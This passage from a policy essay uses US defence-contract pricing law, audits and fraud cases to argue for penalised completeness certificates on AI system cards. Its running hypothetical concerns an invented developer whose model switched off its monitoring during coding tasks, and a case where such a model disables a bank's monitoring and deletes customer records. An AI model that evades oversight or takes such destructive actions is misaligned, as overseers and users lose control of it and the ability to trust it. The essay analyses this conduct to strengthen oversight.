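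The Air Force appealed, arguing that it did not need to prove reliance because Pratt had used the false figures to calculate its price. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this argument in 2006. In 1986, Congress had considered a conclusive presumption of reliance, which contractors could not have rebutted, but instead wrote into TINA that a lack of reliance is a defence.

This rule is reasonable if the aim is only to undo overcharges, since false figures that nobody read probably didn't change the price. But it lets a contractor certify defective data and keep the money because the buyer was careless, and it makes the buyer's paperwork as important as the seller's.

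The Justice Department had meanwhile sued United Technologies in Ohio in 1999, under the False Claims Act and other theories. The case went back and forth between two courts:

- In 2008, the trial court imposed $7.09 million in penalties for Pratt's false statements but found that they had caused no damages.
- In 2010, the appeals court upheld the penalties and told the trial court to reconsider the damages.
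- In 2013, the trial court awarded the government another $657 million.
- In 2015, the appeals court reversed that award. The government's expert had assumed that each dollar of overstated cost became a dollar of overpayment, and had refused to consider how competition with GE affected the price.
- In 2016, the trial court ordered United Technologies to give up $1,176,619 it had gained in the first year of the contract, plus interest.

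The final total was $11.1 million, including $2.8 million in interest, according to Bartlit Beck, the law firm that defended United Technologies. The case had taken 17 years, and the false statements were 33 years old.

The government did not have to prove that it had lost anything to get the money it recovered. The False Claims Act's penalties apply to each false claim, even if damages are zero. In the last round, the government also asked the court to measure Pratt's gain instead of the government's loss, a remedy called disgorgement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio's *United States v. United Technologies Corp* (2016) explains the calculation. The court had earlier attributed $23.8 million of the first year's payments to the fraud. Pratt later gave retroactive discounts worth about $22.6 million, which left roughly $1.2 million for Pratt to hand over.

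### Raytheon

The government did much better in October 2024, when Raytheon admitted to withholding cost data and settled. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*, the company admitted to two criminal schemes, one in 2012 and 2013 and the other in 2017 and 2018. Its employees gave the Pentagon false information to raise the prices of two contracts, for Patriot missile systems and for operating and maintaining a radar system. The Pentagon overpaid by more than $111 million.

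Prosecutors charged Raytheon with two counts of major fraud but deferred the prosecution. The company agreed to pay a criminal penalty of about $147 million and hire an independent monitor for three years.

A separate civil settlement under the False Claims Act covered a longer period and more contracts. Raytheon agreed to pay $428 million for knowingly failing to provide truthful cost data between 2009 and 2020, and for billing some costs twice. About $219 million of this was restitution, according to Arnold & Porter's *The High Cost of Inaccurate Cost Information* (2024), so the company paid a little less than double the loss instead of triple. It received credit for investigating itself, handing over incriminating evidence and admitting liability. It admitted, among other things, that it had found ways to use less labour and did not disclose the savings when it recertified its data.

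The civil and criminal payments for defective pricing came to $574.7 million. The $950 million in the headline also covers bribes to a Qatari official and related export violations.

A former employee had filed a whistleblower suit over part of the conduct. She received $4.2 million, 18% of the nearly $24 million the government recovered on her claims. DCAA auditors had also noticed suspicious conduct during a TINA audit and referred it to investigators, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts (*Raytheon Agrees to Pay Over $950 Million in Connection with Defective Pricing*).

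The two cases ended differently partly because Raytheon cooperated and admitted overcharging, while United Technologies fought over causation. Raytheon also sold without competition, so the government did not have to account for a rival's prices. Both differences matter for AI, because a developer that disputes every step could keep a case going for years, and most developers have competitors.

### How much of the money comes back

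Most cases never reach a court. DCAA recommends a price reduction, and a contracting officer decides how much of it to uphold, or "sustain". GAO reported these totals for the Pentagon:

| Fiscal year | Reduction auditors recommended | Amount officers sustained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $587.3 million | $284.7 million | 49% |
| 1989 | $374.4 million | $176.4 million | 47% |
| 1990 | $416.9 million | $196.4 million | 47% |
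| 1991 | $226.6 million | $93.0 million | 41% |
| 1992 | $238.6 million | $95.2 million | 40% |
| All five years | $1,843.8 million | $845.7 million | 46% |

Even these percentages may be too high. The Pentagon had reported 40% for one group of cases, but when GAO checked the documents, the true figure was 29%. GAO had picked large cases instead of a random sample, so the error may have been smaller across all cases.

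In 29 of the 67 settlements GAO examined, the officer had reduced or dismissed the claim because the audit contained an error or its evidence was inconclusive. One audit recommended recovering $5.3 million because a contractor had not disclosed suppliers' prices that it had before it signed its certificate. But the officer found that the contractor did not yet have those prices when the two sides agreed on the contract price, three weeks before the signature.

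In other cases officers seem to have given up too much. A 1986 audit found more than $37 million of overpricing in a $605 million purchase of combat vehicles. The contractor said it had received new quotes for raw materials too late to pass them on, and the officer accepted this even though the quotes had arrived eight days before certification. This should have been a weak argument under *Sylvania*, where the court rejected a similar excuse about slow internal communication. More than four years after the audit, the Army settled for a little over $5 million.

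Officers often compromised because going to court would cost too much, or because nobody could prove what had happened. In one Navy case, neither side could show whether the contractor had disclosed a supplier's updated quote, so they split the $500,000 in dispute. An AI regulator could avoid this kind of argument by keeping a dated copy of everything a developer hands over.

Settlements were slow even when the contractor wanted to pay. One company found its own error, reported it to the Air Force and recommended reducing the contract by $3.2 million, but the Air Force took about three and a half years to adjust it. The cases took around two and a half years on average.

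The sustained share rose to 57% in the first half of fiscal year 1993, but the Pentagon did not know whether this would last. DCAA had recently reviewed more than 1,000 of its old reports and removed $169 million of recommendations it could not support. Dropping weak claims raises the percentage without recovering more money, so the percentage is a poor measure of how well the system works.

More recent totals are hard to trust. The Pentagon's inspector general tested 50 records of how officials had followed up on DCAA's audits and found errors in 41, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon Clerks Entered Wrong Data for Post-Contract Audits Much of the Time* (2016). Some cases have still ended well for the government. Muskopf settled 50 cases and recovered more than $50 million, and she credits an Air Force lawyer who taught her the case law. DCAA describes a newer case, over a contract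 to process military health insurance claims, in which the government recovered the full amount auditors had recommended, as part of a $5.9 million price reduction. But Muskopf notes that most contracting officers never handle a defective pricing case, so few learn how.

### A safety disclosure has no price to reduce

TINA's basic remedy depends on a buyer having paid too much. Larkfield publishes its system card for free, so if the card omits the red team's finding that the model switched off its monitoring in 3 of 10 long coding tasks, no contract price rises by an amount a court could calculate.

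Proving reliance is an even bigger problem. Customers, regulators, journalists and researchers may read parts of the card, but most people who use the model will never open it. Under the reasoning in *Wynne*, Larkfield could defend itself by showing that nobody had read the section on monitoring, or that its customers had chosen the model because it was cheap. It could strengthen this defence by making the card longer and duller, so that fewer people read it. A safety rule should therefore treat the omission as the violation if a prudent evaluator would have cared about the missing fact. Proof of reliance should matter only when somebody asks for compensation.

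Fixed penalties are probably the best general substitute, with other remedies for particular kinds of cases.

A regulator seeking a fixed penalty would have to prove that Larkfield had a significant fact reasonably available and did not disclose it. It would not have to prove who relied on the card or how much they lost, just as Pratt's $7.09 million in penalties stood despite a finding of no damages. But the law would have to define a violation. Larkfield's omission could count as one violation, as three because the model switched off its monitoring three times, or as a new one for every day the card stayed online. Counting each omitted fact once would be simpler, and the amount could depend on fault. A company that searched carefully and missed the red team's message might pay a small sum, one that never searched ten times as much, and one that hid the message a hundred times as much. The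 amounts would still be somewhat arbitrary, and a rich company could treat a low penalty as an ordinary business expense.

A fine set as a share of revenue scales with the company's size, and the European Union already sets its largest fines this way. But a percentage of the whole company's revenue can be unfair. Google earns a lot from advertising, so it would pay far more than a company that sells only AI models, even if both left out the same fact about similar models. A percentage of the revenue from the model would be more closely related to the violation.

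The government could instead take only what the developer gained from the omission, as the Ohio court did with Pratt. Suppose Larkfield's new model earns $400 million a month, and disclosing the red team's finding would have delayed its release by three weeks. The early release then brought in about $280 million. The Ohio court noted that the government needs only a "reasonable approximation" of the gain. But Larkfield would argue that the repair would have taken two days, or that customers would have kept paying for its older model in the meantime. The court also measured gain by net profit, which could be zero for a developer that spends more on its models than it earns. And if Larkfield used the model only internally, there would be no sales to measure. Gain is therefore more useful for increasing a penalty in clear cases than as the only remedy.

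Repayment on government contracts comes closest to TINA. An agency that pays Larkfield $30 million a year could require a complete certificate and demand money back if the certificate was defective. But the agency would have trouble proving how much it had overpaid. In the engine case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the government has no damages if it paid no more than fair market value, and it wanted the trial court to start with GE's prices. If a rival sold a similar model for $30 million, Larkfield could argue that the agency got what it paid for.

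The contract could avoid this by setting the sum in advance, for example a refund of 20% of the fees for any significant omission. Courts generally enforce such clauses only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the agency would have to explain how it chose 20%. The refund would be $6 million, less than three hours of revenue for Larkfield, which brings in $20 billion a year. The False Claims Act would be a bigger threat, because submitting a false certificate to get paid could expose Larkfield to whistleblower suits and per-claim penalties. Agencies could use such clauses without a new law, but the clauses would apply only to developers that want government customers.

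Suspending deployment is the only one of these remedies that can prevent harm directly. The rough equivalent in procurement law is barring a company from new contracts, and the Justice Department referred Raytheon's admissions to the officials who decide whether to do that. A regulator might order Larkfield to withdraw its model until it had filed a corrected certificate and the regulator had read it. At $400 million a month in sales, a ten-day suspension would cost Larkfield about $133 million, and the regulator would not have to calculate anyone's loss.

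However, a suspension also hurts customers who did nothing wrong, such as a hospital that runs its scheduling on the model. Regulators might hesitate to order one, just as contracting officers hesitated to use TINA's much milder penalty. A narrower order would be easier to use. For example, the regulator could stop Larkfield from offering long autonomous coding tasks, where the red team saw the problem, and leave the rest of the service running. A suspension shouldn't follow automatically when a company corrects its own certificate, because that would give the company a strong reason to keep quiet, but the regulator should still be able to order one if the corrected facts show that the model is dangerous. If Larkfield had let people download the model, a suspension could not recall those copies.

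A presumption of causation would help people a model has already injured. Suppose Larkfield's model switches off a bank's monitoring software during a long coding task and deletes customer records. The bank can show that Larkfield left the red team's finding out of its card. But it would normally also have to prove that disclosure would have prevented the damage, and Larkfield holds most of the evidence about what it would have done. The law could presume that the omission caused the harm if the missing fact concerned the same danger. Some American courts similarly presume in product liability cases that a user would have followed a proper warning.

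Larkfield should be able to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that it had told the bank privately about the finding and that the bank had used the model for long tasks anyway. But TINA's presumption would be too weak a model. Once Pratt produced evidence against reliance, the Air Force had to prove that it had relied, and it failed even though it was the buyer and had its own files. An injured outsider has much less evidence, so the burden of proof should stay with the developer throughout.

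A presumption like this would match the payment to the actual harm and let people sue without waiting for a regulator. It would do nothing about an omission that happened not to hurt anyone, or about a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. It would also be hard to apply when many people suffer small losses, or when a criminal uses the model and leaves no record. For these cases, the law would still need penalties that apply before anyone gets hurt.

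## Audits, insiders and the cost of checking

The government usually finds a defective certificate when its auditors read the contractor's files or when someone who works for the contractor comes forward. Both methods have weaknesses that would carry over to an AI rule.

### An audit of Ostrander's certificate

The Defense Contract Audit Agency's *Truth in Negotiations Audit* (2026) lists the steps its staff follow when they check a certificate after the contract is signed. Suppose Ostrander, the invented gearbox maker, has delivered its gearboxes to the Army and never disclosed the email in which its supplier Pell cut the price of bearings by $800,000.

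The auditors first decide whether the contract is worth auditing. They confirm the date of the final payment from several sources, because their right to examine Ostrander's records ends three years after that payment. They ask the Army's contracting officer to confirm having relied on Ostrander's data. Then they read the officer's record of the negotiation and compare each large cost in the agreed price with what Ostrander spent. The price assumed $14 million for bearings, but Ostrander paid $13.2 million, so the auditors can start with that gap. If they see little risk, they write a memo and close the case.

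If the auditors go ahead, Ostrander explains its final certified figures and the main events of the negotiation to them. They draw up a chronology of the last proposal, the final sweep and the certificate. They ask how Ostrander made sure its data were complete, and they can request a separate audit of Pell.

Next, they reconstruct what Ostrander knew when it agreed on the price on September 10. For the bearings, they go through the buyer's whole file, including quotes, letters, counter-offers and purchase orders, and find Pell's email of September 2. For labour, which Ostrander had used its own judgment to estimate at 95 hours per gearbox, they check whether it withheld more relevant past data. They also look at pay rates that managers approved soon after the certificate, in case the managers had already decided on them.

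Some of the suggested checks look for records that predate the certificate, although the legal cutoff is normally the date of the price agreement. An auditor who followed only those suggestions could wrongly blame Ostrander for the steel supplier's email of September 14. One of the audits GAO reviewed in 1993 failed because of this mistake.

Before they calculate the overcharge, the auditors check that the Army had not found the lower bearing price on its own. They also send the contracting officer a memo to confirm that Ostrander did not disclose the price and that the officer relied on the old one. Such a memo could have helped the Air Force in the jet engine case, where its officials testified about their reliance some 17 years later. But the memo records what an officer remembers after the award, so notes from the negotiation are better evidence.

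The draft report has to explain how each finding meets all five elements of defective pricing. The auditors discuss the draft with Ostrander at an exit conference. If they suspect fraud, they instead refer the matter to investigators without telling Ostrander.

This method works because the contractor's later spending shows where its data may have been wrong. An AI auditor would need a substitute, such as the developer's logs from after release. If Larkfield, the invented AI developer, reported that its model evaded monitoring in 1% of test runs, and those logs showed 10%, an auditor would know which test records to check first. TINA's auditors have years to request records, so an AI rule would also have to stop developers from deleting test transcripts after a few months.

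### 11,361 audits

DCAA completed 11,361 audits of pricing data in fiscal years 1987 to 1991, according to GAO's *Status of Defective Pricing* (1992). Auditors found defective pricing in 36% of the main contracts and 38% of the subcontracts they covered. They recommended recovering $3.67 billion, about 0.8% of the $443 billion in contracts they examined, and contracting officers upheld roughly half of that amount.

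A small share of contractors was responsible for most of the reported defective pricing. GAO's *A Low Percentage of Contractors Are Responsible for Most Reported Defective Pricing* (1992) attributes 80% of the dollar value to 116 contractors, about 6% of those audited, counting each unit of a company separately. In 1991 one manufacturing unit of Pratt & Whitney accounted for $389 million, more than half of that year's total. When defective pricing is this concentrated, it makes sense to audit some contractors much more than others. DCAA did so based on weaknesses in a contractor's estimating and accounting systems, how often earlier audits had found defective pricing, and how much money was involved.

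The share of audits with findings fell sharply over the five years:

| Fiscal year | Audits | Audits with findings | Share, main contracts | Share, subcontracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1,592 | 784 | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| 1990 | about 3,060 | 1,070 | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| 1991 | 3,028 | 650 | 21.1% | 22.6% |

(The total for 1990 is a calculation from GAO's percentages.)

The fall in the share of audits with findings does not by itself show that contractors became more honest because they expected an audit. From 1987 to 1990 the number of audits nearly doubled, and the number with findings rose. If DCAA started with the most suspicious contracts and then moved on to less suspicious ones, the share with findings would have fallen even if no contractor had changed its behaviour.

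The drop from 1990 to 1991 is better evidence of deterrence, because the number of audits hardly changed while findings fell by 39%. But the auditors were looking at different contracts in 1991. The total value of the main contracts they audited fell by 36%, which GAO gives as part of the reason they found less money. The auditors may also have become stricter about evidence, since DCAA soon afterwards withdrew many old recommendations that it couldn't support. And the audits covered contracts from earlier years, when Congress was adding interest and penalties and removing the sole-source defence. Contractors may have responded to those changes more than to the auditors.

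The worst offenders don't seem to have been deterred much. Of the 26 contractors behind 80% of the defective pricing in 1991, 17 had been in the same group in at least one of the four previous years, and four had been in it every year.

DCAA has some evidence of deterrence from a different kind of audit, which checks the costs contractors bill after doing the work. In fiscal year 2024, contractors withdrew $4.2 billion of these costs from 1,229 submissions, according to DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025). They withdrew some because they knew an audit was coming, but the total also includes costs they withdrew after an auditor questioned them, which is detection rather than deterrence.

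An AI regulator could measure deterrence properly if it audited a few randomly chosen certificates every year as well as the suspicious ones. If auditors found fewer omissions in the random sample over time, the decline could not be due to a change in how they picked cases.

### About 20 audits a year

By 2018 DCAA had almost stopped doing these pricing audits; the annual number had fallen by more than 99% since 1991. It completed 21 in fiscal year 2018 and 20 in 2019, and planned as many as 60 for 2020, according to Perkins Coie's *DCAA Plans Significant Increase in Defective Pricing Audits*, which cites Bloomberg News. The law firm notes that DCAA had just cleared a backlog of audits of billed costs.

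The latest figures suggest that it hasn't recovered. The Pentagon's inspector general counted 10 defective pricing reports from April to September 2025 (DoD OIG, 2026). But auditors questioned $206.5 million in those reports, an average of more than $20 million each, compared with about $320,000 in the audits of 1987 to 1991. DCAA now seems to pick a few big contracts where it expects to find a lot. In one report, auditors recommended a $74.1 million reduction because a contractor hadn't submitted its most current labour hours. In another, they recommended a $29.7 million reduction for Alsalam Aerospace Industries, mostly for labour costs.

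DCAA is trying to do more. *DCAA's Annual Update* (Calabrese, Galindo and Alba, 2026) reports that the agency has set up a central team to manage these audits and is building a database of leads to help pick them. These changes should help auditors notice patterns across contractors, although a contractor with a medium-sized contract can still expect that nobody will ever check its certificate.

Problems can also remain unresolved after auditors find them. At the end of September 2025, contracting officers had missed their deadlines on 644 DCAA post-award reports of all kinds, including pricing reports. Another 216 were waiting for court cases to finish, and 32 for criminal investigations.

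### What the checking costs

DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis* lists 3,778 authorised staff and $707.9 million in funding, or about $187,000 per person. The agency lost staff that year when the government offered federal employees paid resignation. Pricing audits are a small part of its work, which also includes reviewing proposals before the government agrees to a price.

DCAA says it saved $7.60 for every dollar it spent in 2025. The return on pricing audits alone is harder to work out because DCAA reports them together with audits of accounting systems and standards. In 2024 these audits together cost $177 million and saved $2 billion, or $11.30 per dollar. But $1.7 billion of the savings was an estimate of what better accounting systems were worth. Without it, the audits saved about $1.70 per dollar, not counting any overcharging they deterred.

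Audits before the price agreement do better. Reynolds, in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*, puts their return at $16.20 per dollar for 2025. They are also faster, averaging 96 days in 2024, compared with 291 for the group that includes pricing audits. This is a strong reason to check an AI certificate before release or soon after, because Larkfield might replace its model twice in 291 days.

Compliance also takes up contractors' staff time, which goes to collecting data, sweeping and answering auditors. *The DoD Regulatory Cost Premium* (Coopers & Lybrand and TASC, 1994), still the best-known estimate despite its age, estimated that TINA added about 1.3% to contractors' costs, excluding materials they bought, and that all the Pentagon's special rules together added about 18%. Auditors from 1987 to 1991 found defective pricing worth only 0.8% of the contracts they examined, so TINA would look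 like a bad deal if its only benefit were the money recovered afterwards. Its main benefit should be that the Army bargains with better information, but nobody has a good estimate of how much that saves.

### Congress steps back

Congress recently decided that fewer contracts warrant this effort. It exempted "nontraditional" contractors and raised the threshold for certified data from $2.5 million to $10 million. The threshold for the government's cost accounting standards is also rising, from $7.5 million to $35 million, and from 2028 DCAA may no longer sit on the board that writes those standards, Reynolds reports.

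The Pentagon also uses a lighter procedure called TINA Lite. According to Calabrese and colleagues, DCAA helps the contracting officer understand what historical data a contractor has "readily available" and why the rest is hard to gather. The officer can then ask for data the contractor can supply quickly. This should shorten the sweep, but a contractor that keeps poor records, or exaggerates how poor they are, may have to hand over less.

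Reformers have a reasonable case. The Pentagon takes months to award large contracts, and a software company that has never sold to it may not want to build a special accounting system for one order. DCAA itself has endorsed reform to remove "costly burdens and barriers" that keep the best sellers away. Audits of small contracts also find little money. In the years GAO studied, 547 audits of main contracts under $500,000 found $14.6 million, or about $27,000 each. Officers upheld half of that, so many of these audits probably cost more than they recovered.

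But where auditors found defective pricing, it was largest as a percentage of contract value on small contracts. It averaged 7.1% for main contracts under $10 million and 11.2% for subcontracts of that size, compared with 0.7% and 2.9% for those of at least $100 million. Allowing for inflation, $10 million today is worth roughly what $4 million was in 1990, so the new threshold exempts many of the contracts where the percentages were highest. It affects suppliers most, because their contracts tend to be smaller. Pell still has to certify its data because it charges Ostrander $13.2 million, but a supplier that charges $6 million no longer does.

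The exemption for nontraditional contractors is harder to defend. It covers companies that haven't recently held a Pentagon contract subject to the full cost accounting standards, and has no size limit. Larkfield, with revenue of $20 billion a year, could qualify. This makes little difference when it sells the Pentagon the same model that everyone else buys, since commercial products were already exempt. But if Larkfield built a $300 million target-selection system that only the Pentagon would ever buy, and no other company bid, it would not have to certify its costs, even though Congress wrote TINA for this kind of purchase. The higher threshold for the accounting standards will probably let more companies qualify.

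The Pentagon also has no experience checking the estimates of a new company that has never worked for the government. Exempting small or first-time sellers would serve the reformers' purpose, and the exemption could end once a company's military sales passed, say, $100 million a year.

The exemption removes DCAA's reason to audit the supplier, but it doesn't remove any safety tests for military AI systems, because TINA concerns prices. If Congress attached a safety certificate to the same rules, the newest AI suppliers would be exempt from the certificate too.

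### Who could audit an AI certificate

An AI auditor would need access to records that the developer did not choose to show, and enough people to read them. It should also be able to report its findings even if the developer objects. DCAA does well on access because the law gives it a right to the records and a contractor can't replace it with a friendlier auditor. It does not publish most of its reports, but it gives them to the officer who can demand the money.

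The closest equivalent in AI is METR's arrangement with Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. It compared these employees to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

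Unlike METR's earlier reviewers, someone with a staff member's access can read the discussion behind a document and may come across an incident that no document mentions. In Larkfield's case, such a person could have been in the chat where the red team posted its finding. But Anthropic gave this access voluntarily and presumably could end it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Six people also can't read much of the record at a company whose search for break-ins covered 481 million transcripts. They would have to search it with AI, preferably using a system that Anthropic didn't choose or set up.

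OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Having four assessors adds expertise and makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to shape the overall findings. The agreed scopes are a bigger problem for completeness, because an omission can fall outside all four. If one assessor studies Larkfield's monitoring and another its biological tests, there may be no one examining how the company chose among its 12 checkpoints. At least one assessor should be free to follow a lead anywhere in the company.

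More companies should soon have outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The agreement follows from the voluntary White House accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, so the first auditors may start without an agreed standard to audit against. Because the companies hire the auditors, an auditor who wants to be rehired also has a reason to be lenient.

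| Arrangement | Access | Who picks the auditor | Capacity | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCAA, for comparison | Legal right to records | The government | 3,778 authorised staff for all its audits | Reports to the contracting officer |
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic | Six people | Yes, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI | Four organisations | Yes, but OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
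| White House accord | Not yet clear | Each company | One or more auditors at each of six companies | Not yet clear |

All of these arrangements could be called audits, but they would give readers very different amounts of assurance. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous checking that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. They call for independent auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information.

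With a scale like this, an auditor who can't reveal the evidence could still publish the level next to the conclusion, and readers would know roughly how thoroughly the auditor had checked. But a scale doesn't provide the auditors, and the higher levels would need many more people than METR has at Anthropic. A certificate of completeness is also hard to audit. An auditor can test a claimed refusal rate in a few weeks with limited access, but to show that nothing is missing, it has to consider that the developer may have hidden something. For instance, a low-level audit could check Larkfield's index of test runs against its computing records, but it could not rule out that staff had moved an embarrassing test to a system the auditor didn't know about.

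The number of audits should be manageable. The six companies in the accord might release about 30 important models a year in total, whereas thousands of defence contracts might need checking. AI experts are expensive, but if a regulator hired 60 auditors at four times the cost of a DCAA employee, it would spend about $45 million a year, which is less than a day of Larkfield's revenue. Paying the auditors would probably be easier than finding 60 qualified people who don't already work for a developer.

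The regulator could also hire private firms, as DCAA does for some audits of billed costs, with 121 such assignments going to independent accountants in 2024. If the regulator picked the firm and paid it out of a fee on all developers, the firm wouldn't lose a client by finding an omission.

### Rewards for insiders

The Larkfield red-team member who saw the model switch off its monitoring knew about the omission as soon as she read the system card. An auditor might take months to find her transcripts. Employees also know about events that are poorly documented, such as a manager's request to stop running a test.

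The False Claims Act rewards employees who report fraud against the government. In a qui tam suit, a private person sues on the government's behalf, and the case stays secret at first while the Justice Department investigates. The person normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over the case, and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. The former Raytheon employee who received $4.2 million had brought a qui tam suit. The Act also protects employees against retaliation, with remedies that include reinstatement and double back pay.

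The red-team member could sue only if Larkfield's omission had led to a false claim for government money. That could happen if Larkfield sold its model to an agency under a $30-million-a-year contract that required a complete certificate. If a court put the agency's damages at $6 million, Larkfield would owe triple that, $18 million, and with the department's help she would receive $2.7 million to $4.5 million. If the court found no damages, Larkfield would owe only the penalties. At about $29,000 for each of twelve monthly bills, these would total $348,000, and her share would be $52,000 to $87,000. An AI researcher can own company shares worth far more than that, and may lose some of them by leaving.

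A safety law could instead give insiders a share of its own penalties, so that the reward would not depend on a government sale. But a large reward might lead someone to wait until a small omission carried a large penalty, or to skip the internal report that would have got the system card corrected within a day. The law could reduce both problems by paying more to people who came forward quickly, and by letting an employee who reported the omission internally first keep their place in line for the reward.

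Existing AI laws protect whistleblowers but offer them little money. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Larkfield's red-team member would probably qualify for this protection. An engineer on another team who happened to read her transcripts might have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

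That list of recipients omits outside evaluators such as METR, which matters more now that developers are giving them inside access. An embedded auditor learns a lot from ordinary conversations with staff, who need to know what they may say.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear this can be. On October 9, 2026, the company said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said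 that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, even when it is going to an evaluator. For example, criminals could use stolen details of a model's safeguards to get around them. But employees who are unsure of the rules usually say less, so OpenAI's remaining staff may well have become more careful about what they tell METR, whatever the real reason for the firings.

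A certificate law could state clearly that any employee may give the auditor any record the certificate covers, through a secure channel, without asking a manager first. The auditor would owe the company confidentiality, so that a report to the auditor did not become a leak. If the company later fired the employee, it would have to prove that it would have done so even without the disclosure. The employee would still have to follow the rules on storing and sending the records, and could be fired for posting them online.

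The channel would also make audits cheaper. DCAA's new database is meant to collect leads. In 2024 the agency sent its field offices 258 disclosures that contractors had made to the Pentagon's inspector general. An AI auditor with a message from the red team would know which ten transcripts to read first.

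## When the threat of liability makes a disclosure believable

Sellers sometimes reveal bad news about their products without any legal duty, because buyers would otherwise assume something worse. But this happens only if buyers know the seller has the information, and readers of a system card usually don't know what information the developer has. A certificate of completeness backed by a large enough penalty could fix this, although it might also give developers a reason not to look for problems.

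### Three grades of product

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI model in its payment systems for a year, and Larkfield, the invented developer, offers one. The bank would pay $90 million for a model that never evades monitoring, $60 million for one that rarely does, and $30 million for one that often does. It thinks the three grades are equally likely, and it knows that Larkfield has tested the model and could prove the result.

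If developers always kept quiet, the bank would pay the average, $60 million. But a developer with a top-grade model would rather show its result and get $90 million. The bank therefore concludes that a silent developer has a middle- or bottom-grade model, worth $45 million on average. Now a developer with a middle-grade model does better by showing its result too. Only the bottom grade is left, so the bank pays a silent developer $30 million, and a developer gains nothing by hiding a bad result.

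Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes of apples. If a box can hold 100 apples and the seller won't say how many are inside, buyers should assume it is empty. If the seller says "at least six", they should assume exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman assumed sellers tell the truth, because buyers can count the apples after the sale and hold the seller to a guarantee.

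Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result and pointed out that it assumes buyers can verify not only facts about the product but also the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Milgrom also studied a buyer who has time to review only some of the data. The seller shows the most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. If Larkfield ran 12 tests and reported four, the bank could assume that the missing eight results were no better than the worst of those four. But the bank has to know that Larkfield ran 12 tests, which an index of every test run would show.

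### When nobody knows whether the seller knows

Managers often keep quiet about information that would move their company's share price, such as earnings forecasts. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained that this silence can last because investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding a forecast or doesn't have one.

Imagine that the bank is considering six developers. Three never tested whether their models evade monitoring, and those models are worth $60 million on average. The other three ran the test, and each found a different grade. The developers with top and middle models publish their results. That leaves four silent developers, and the bank can't tell which of them has the bottom model. It will pay each the average for the group:

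(60 + 60 + 60 + 30) ÷ 4 = $52.5 million

The developer with the bad result gets $22.5 million more than its model is worth to the bank. The three that never ran the test each get $7.5 million less than their models are worth, because the bank suspects them of hiding a bad result.

Hiding a result pays less when the bank expects more developers to have run the test. If the bank thought nine in ten had run it, the bank would pay a silent developer only $37.5 million. If it thought all of them had, the price would fall to $30 million, as in the first example.

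Readers of a system card with no section on monitoring are in the same position as the bank. Many customers are even easier to fool because they assume the model is safe without reading the card. According to *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small share of such optimists weakens a firm's incentive to disclose voluntarily. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also warns that developers may be reluctant to publish stress tests that suggest their safeguards are inadequate.

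### What a certificate adds

If Larkfield certifies that it has disclosed every relevant result, and its card reports no monitoring test, the bank can conclude that Larkfield has no result from that test. The three developers that never ran the test can sign truthfully and get $60 million each. The developer with the bottom model must either publish its result and accept $30 million or sign a false statement.

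Developers with nothing to hide should therefore want a believable certificate. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, note that firms without information would like to prove they have none, perhaps by hiring an auditor. They assume this wouldn't work, because a private auditor can't find out what a firm knows. The state has a better chance, since it can demand documents and make people testify under oath. An AI evaluator that works inside a company by agreement has better access than most private auditors, but it can't compel anyone to testify.

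A voluntary certificate might spread on its own. If honest developers can sign easily, customers should wonder why another developer refuses. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) makes the related point that, if the law requires a truthful answer, a buyer can turn voluntary disclosure into a duty by asking, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" But a developer could also refuse to sign because the company-wide search is expensive or because its lawyers are nervous. A compulsory certificate would remove those excuses.

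The certificate can be useful even if some developers lie. If one in five developers with a bottom model signed falsely, the bank would still pay about $58.1 million for a model whose developer had certified having no test result. The fewer developers lie, the closer this price gets to $60 million, so the value of the certificate depends on the penalty for lying.

### How large the penalty has to be

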